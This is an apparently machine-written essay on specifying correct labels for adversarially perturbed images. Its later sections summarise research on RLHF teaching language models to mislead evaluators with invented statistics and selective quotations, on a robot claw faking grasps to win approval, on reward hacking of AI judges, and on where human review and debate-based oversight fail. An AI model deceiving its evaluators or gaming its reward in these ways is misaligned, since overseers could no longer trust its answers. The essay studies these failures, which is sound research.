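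One way to score a model against soft labels is to measure how much its probabilities overlap with people's shares:

$$s(z)=\sum_c \min\{h_c(z),\,q_c(z)\}$$

The score is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they have no class in common. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure of this kind, called soft accuracy, which Kurniawan and colleagues proposed in 2025. A robustness score could take the worst overlap for each photograph and average over the test set:

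$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{z\in Z(x)} s(z)\Big]$$

Here $Z(x)$ contains the original photograph and the altered versions that people have labelled. For the ten-person example, the scores would be:

| Model's probability of "cat", before and after | Overlap before | Overlap after | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, then 100% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100%, then 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60%, then 60% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
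| 50%, then 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 60%, then 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model whose answers shift with people's gets full marks, and one that stays certain of "cat" does worst. A model that always hedges also does well, but it would score only 0.5 on a picture that everyone calls a cat, so the test has to include plenty of clear images.

The labels must come from people who have seen the altered pictures. Reusing CIFAR-10H's shares, which record how people labelled the original photographs, would repeat the standard test's assumption that the alteration doesn't affect what people see. At 51 answers per image, labelling one altered version of each CIFAR-10 test photograph would take about half a million judgements. Testing another model would require new judgements, because the attack would find different perturbations.

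Small panels also lower the score of even a perfect model. If the true split is 60–40 and ten people vote, a model that predicts exactly that split will have an average overlap of only 0.88 with the panel, because the panel's shares vary by chance. Raters also have habits that carry over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, in one dataset, the best number of raters per item rises from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounts for such habits.

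*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* also objects that soft scores measure whether a model's uncertainty matches people's, not whether the model makes good decisions. A car's vision system might match people perfectly by giving "pedestrian" a probability of 40%, but its designers still have to decide whether 40% is enough to brake.

Soft labels also depend on who is in the pool, as well as on how the experimenter words the question. If a share $w_g$ of the pool comes from group $g$, the soft label is

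$$h(z)=\sum_g w_g\,h_g(z)$$

Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another call a picture a cat. If two thirds of the pool come from the first group, the soft label is 60% "cat". If one third do, it is 40%. This is the same shift as in the ten-person example, although nobody has altered the picture.

Having the same people judge both versions prevents this mix-up, but it doesn't settle who those people should be. A large panel can give a precise estimate and still be drawn from the wrong population. Volkov and colleagues used only European annotators and warn that these annotators may have missed cultural nuances in classes such as "abaya". Wei and colleagues plan to recruit people from more varied cultures.

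## What should a specification of correct behaviour say?

A usable specification has to fix which people judge the images, what question they are asked and how long they look, because their answers vary with all three. It has to do this before anyone runs a test. "Label images correctly" leaves a developer unsure what a model should answer for a photograph of a dog that has been altered to look like a bird. "Label images as people do" is little better, because it leaves all three conditions open.

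### The choices a specifier has to make

Let $h_i(x;q,A,t,a)$ be the answer that person $i$ gives to image $x$ when the question is $q$, the permitted answers are $A$, the viewing time is $t$ and the aids are $a$ (a zoom button, say, or the original photograph). A specification can then define the true label as

$$\mathcal{O}(x)=\begin{cases}F(x) & \text{if a fact beyond the image answers } q\\[2pt] C\big(\{h_i(x;q,A,t,a): i\in J\}\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

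Here $J$ is the group of judges, $C$ is the rule for combining their answers, and $F(x)$ is what a measurement or an inspection would find.

The purpose of the label should guide everything in the formula, even though the purpose itself doesn't appear there. For example, if doctors will use the label on a photograph of a mole to decide on treatment, a biopsy should overrule any number of dermatologists. But if the program is meant to predict which patients a dermatologist would want to see, the dermatologists' answers are the label, and the biopsy is irrelevant.

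How long judges view an image and what aids they get should also depend on the purpose of their judgments. They should get every aid that makes them more accurate if their answers substitute for a fact that nobody has checked, but if they represent an audience, they should see what the audience sees, for about as long.

The specification should let people answer "none of these" or "can't tell". In a test of animal pictures, "none of these" is right for a toaster, while "can't tell" is right for a blur that could be a cat or a dog. A model can safely ignore the toaster, but it should request another picture when it gets the blur. The rule for combining people's answers should depend on why they disagree, because a majority vote corrects careless mistakes but hides real disagreement.

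### A road sign and a content-moderation label

Elsayed and Mozer mention attacks on physical objects that make a recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. As with the stickered stop signs described earlier, the correct label depends on what the sign actually is, and a car that doesn't stop is in danger. The same is true if someone alters only the camera's image file. The car should still stop even if the perturbation makes every viewer see a speed limit sign.

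A large enough perturbation may remove all trace of the original sign. The label is still "stop", but no model could determine that from the image, so the best answer is "can't tell" and the car should slow down. A harder case arises when a prankster bolts a speed limit sign over the stop sign. The specification has to state whether the label describes the sign on the pole or the rule in force at the junction. Either way, a fact decides the label, since the road authority's records would show which rule is in force.

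Suppose a platform hides pictures of graphic injuries, and someone alters a harmless photograph so that people see a wound. The rule exists to protect viewers from what they see, so it doesn't matter that the camera never photographed a wound, and no inspection or measurement could show that the viewers are wrong.

A glance may even be the right viewing time for this label. If people scrolling past see a wound, they get the shock the rule is meant to prevent, even if a careful reviewer would recognise a red scarf. When people disagree about how harmful a picture is, as raters often did in the study by Rastogi and colleagues, the platform has to decide whose reactions count.

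| Choice | Road sign | Graphic-injury label |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Obey the traffic rule | Spare viewers a shock |
| Judges | Only where nobody can check the sign | People who represent the platform's users |
| Time and aids | No limit, with other camera frames and a map | As users see it, with a slower look for appeals |
| Question | "Which sign is this?" | "Does this look like a graphic injury?" |
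| Combining answers | Majority, to correct slips | A published threshold, such as 30% of viewers |
| No label | Sign hidden or unreadable | Picture too unclear to judge |
| What overrules the judges | The sign | Nothing |

Some moderation rules do depend on facts, such as whether the person in a picture is under 18. Those labels work like the road sign's, so if a birth certificate contradicted the reviewers, the label should follow the certificate.

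When an alteration misleads everyone, the car's model should keep its answer and the platform's model should change it. Standard adversarial training teaches both models to keep their answers, which would make the platform's model worse at its task.

### When the reviewer sees what the model sees

Organisations often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. How well this works depends on how often the reviewer is wrong about the same images:

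$$\Pr[\text{both wrong}]=\Pr[\text{model wrong}]\times\Pr[\text{reviewer wrong}\mid\text{model wrong}]$$

In Gaziv and colleagues' nine-animal task, people misidentified about 12% of unaltered pictures. If attacks on the model had no effect on people, a human reviewer with that error rate would miss about one successful attack in eight. But with the largest perturbations from a robust model, about 90% of people's answers were wrong, so the reviewer would miss about nine in ten. With targeted perturbations, 60% of people gave the answer the attacker wanted. The reviewer would then often choose the same wrong animal as the model, which would seem to confirm the model's answer.

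A real reviewer would look for longer than the 200 milliseconds in that task, and human review is still a good safeguard against perturbations from ordinary networks.

Hesitation isn't a reliable warning sign. Elsayed and colleagues found that people tended to answer more slowly for adversarial images than for unaltered or flipped controls, but only two comparisons were statistically significant. When neither available answer was right, the pattern reversed, and people answered fastest for the group of images whose perturbations biased them most.

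Elsayed and colleagues argued that if the brain can resist some class of adversarial images, that proves a similar defence is possible for machines. If it can't, they thought researchers should perhaps stop trying to make every model robust and instead design systems that stay secure when a component fails. In such a system, a reviewer needs access to evidence that the attacker hasn't altered, such as an image from a second camera or the file as it was before upload, which helps much more than a second reviewer looking at the same altered file.

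### Small biases in large populations

A perturbation can also influence people without changing any label. Elsayed and colleagues worried about how altered photographs of politicians might affect elections. Veerabadran and colleagues added that software can produce such images automatically and tailor them to a chosen effect.

In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of both studies, connects the results to a broader fear that AI will allow targeted manipulation of people. He showed the audience two pictures altered by at most two steps and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the one perturbed towards "cat", a 60 to 40 split. In the experiments, perturbations of that size produced a bias of only 2 to 3 points, so the show of hands greatly overstates the effect.

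If a million viewers had nothing else to go on, as in the paired-image experiments, a shift of two percentage points would amount to 20,000 choices. But Veerabadran and colleagues note that under ordinary conditions the main content of a picture drives people's answers. A voter also knows much more about a politician than one photograph shows.

Nobody in these experiments made a real decision or saw the pictures in daily life. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether an attack can target a feeling such as trust, rather than a visible category like "cat". All their participants were in North America, and the researchers collected no data on age or sex.

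A specification based on labels would miss this kind of influence, because everyone still correctly sees a politician. It would need a separate limit on how far an alteration may shift a group's responses. Testing such a limit takes many people. Each version of the picture would need about 5,000 answers, from separate groups, for a two-percentage-point shift around an even split to be twice its standard error.

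### Training a system on human approval

An attack on an image searches for whatever changes a judge's answer, and training can do the same when the reward is a person's approval. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 example in which people watched a simulated robot claw through one camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

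Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

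In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

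| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In one condition, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They tried at least as hard after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs.

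The language model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote. The training did not use those tests, so tricks the model learned from an automatic reward also misled people, much as some perturbations designed to fool networks also mislead people.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this. In the question task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model got only the opening of the passage, which in roughly 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer, so it had little to learn except persuasion. When they gave both models the full passage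 and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left the passage out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. That fairly describes a hurried evaluator, but it doesn't explain why the language model should also lack the passage. The critics retested only one of the three conditions and ran no human study. The programming result is therefore the safest of the three, although the training software also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Together, the experiments show that training can produce answers that mislead people when the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones, but not how much ordinary RLHF does this.

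*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but on one benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that pressure to earn high ratings concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

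According to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Three changes improved both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness: giving it explicit guidance on strategy, starting from a better model, and rewarding how it persuades. These changes turn the question $q$ from "Did this convince you?" into "Did it convince you by acceptable means?"

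### Judging by what people would conclude with more help

If hurried people are easy to mislead, a specification could use the answer they would give with more time or better help. Wen and colleagues did this in the question task, taking the correct answers from three to five people with no time limit. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes assisted judgment as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

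One form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in a study of 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

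The gain from debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would have risen by almost nine points if everyone had guessed the second time. With about 100 people in each condition, the gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance.

Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). AI judges gained less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

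Debate can also make a judge harder to exploit during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model was trained on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors when it had no opponent. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. But the critic needed constraints, because otherwise it could also learn to exploit the judge.

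The main objection is that "what people would conclude with more help" is no more definite than "what people think". Someone still has to choose the people, how much time they get and what help they receive, and an assistant can mislead as well as inform. Debate also doesn't settle which question the label should answer. If a photo of a dog is altered to look like a bird, one debater could point to the beak and the other to the file's history. Both would be right until someone specified whether the label describes appearance or origin.

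UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* gives a more precise version of the problem. It treats people as an oracle $H$ that may be systematically wrong about some questions, and looks for a debate procedure that is safe as long as such errors are rare:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big]\le\eta$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of questions and $\eta$ is the largest tolerable share of errors. In the proposed procedure, one debater may overwrite the human answers on up to a share $\eta$ of questions. The other debater can win only with an argument that still holds after these changes, so no conclusion depends on a few human answers that might be wrong.

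The difficulty is choosing $\mu$. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally encounter, but skilled debaters could steer every debate towards those questions. Adversarial images create the same difficulty for judges who have proved reliable only on ordinary photographs.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure $\eta$ without a source of correct answers to compare with. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can give better answers, which helps if $\mu$ is known. But this checks one set of human judgments against another, and the same question applies to the larger team. Inspecting the road sign eventually settles its label, but nothing settles the graphic-injury label. A slower, better-informed panel is just a different panel, perhaps one that resembles the platform's users less.

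Whoever writes the specification might accept less than certainty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, assumes that people will use the system where some errors are tolerable. That assumption may be reasonable for sorting holiday photographs, but it is much harder to defend for recognising stop signs.

### The case for keeping the source label

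Using the source label avoids most of these choices. It requires no further human judgements once the dataset exists, whereas soft labels for altered CIFAR-10 images would take about half a million per model. Two laboratories that run the same attack on the same model will also get the same score, which they might not if each recruited its own judges.

Using the original image's label has another advantage, which matters more as attacks get better at misleading people. That label exists before the attack begins, so no perturbation can influence it. The attack may also mislead people who label the altered image afterwards.

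At small budgets, the source label is also hard to dispute, because people usually still name the original object. But a small number of steps doesn't guarantee that they will, as the invalid CIFAR-10 images at eight steps showed.

A specifier can therefore use the source label and check a sample. If judges look at $n$ randomly chosen altered images and find none whose label has changed, then with 95% confidence the true share is below about

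$$\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 images, that is 1%. Five judges per image would make 1,500 judgements, a tiny fraction of the half million. The sample has to come from the images the attack produced against the model under test, including those on which the model kept its answer. Otherwise the check would miss invariance errors. If the judges find changed labels, the tester can report the share of changed labels beside the robustness score, or lower the perturbation budget until the changes disappear.
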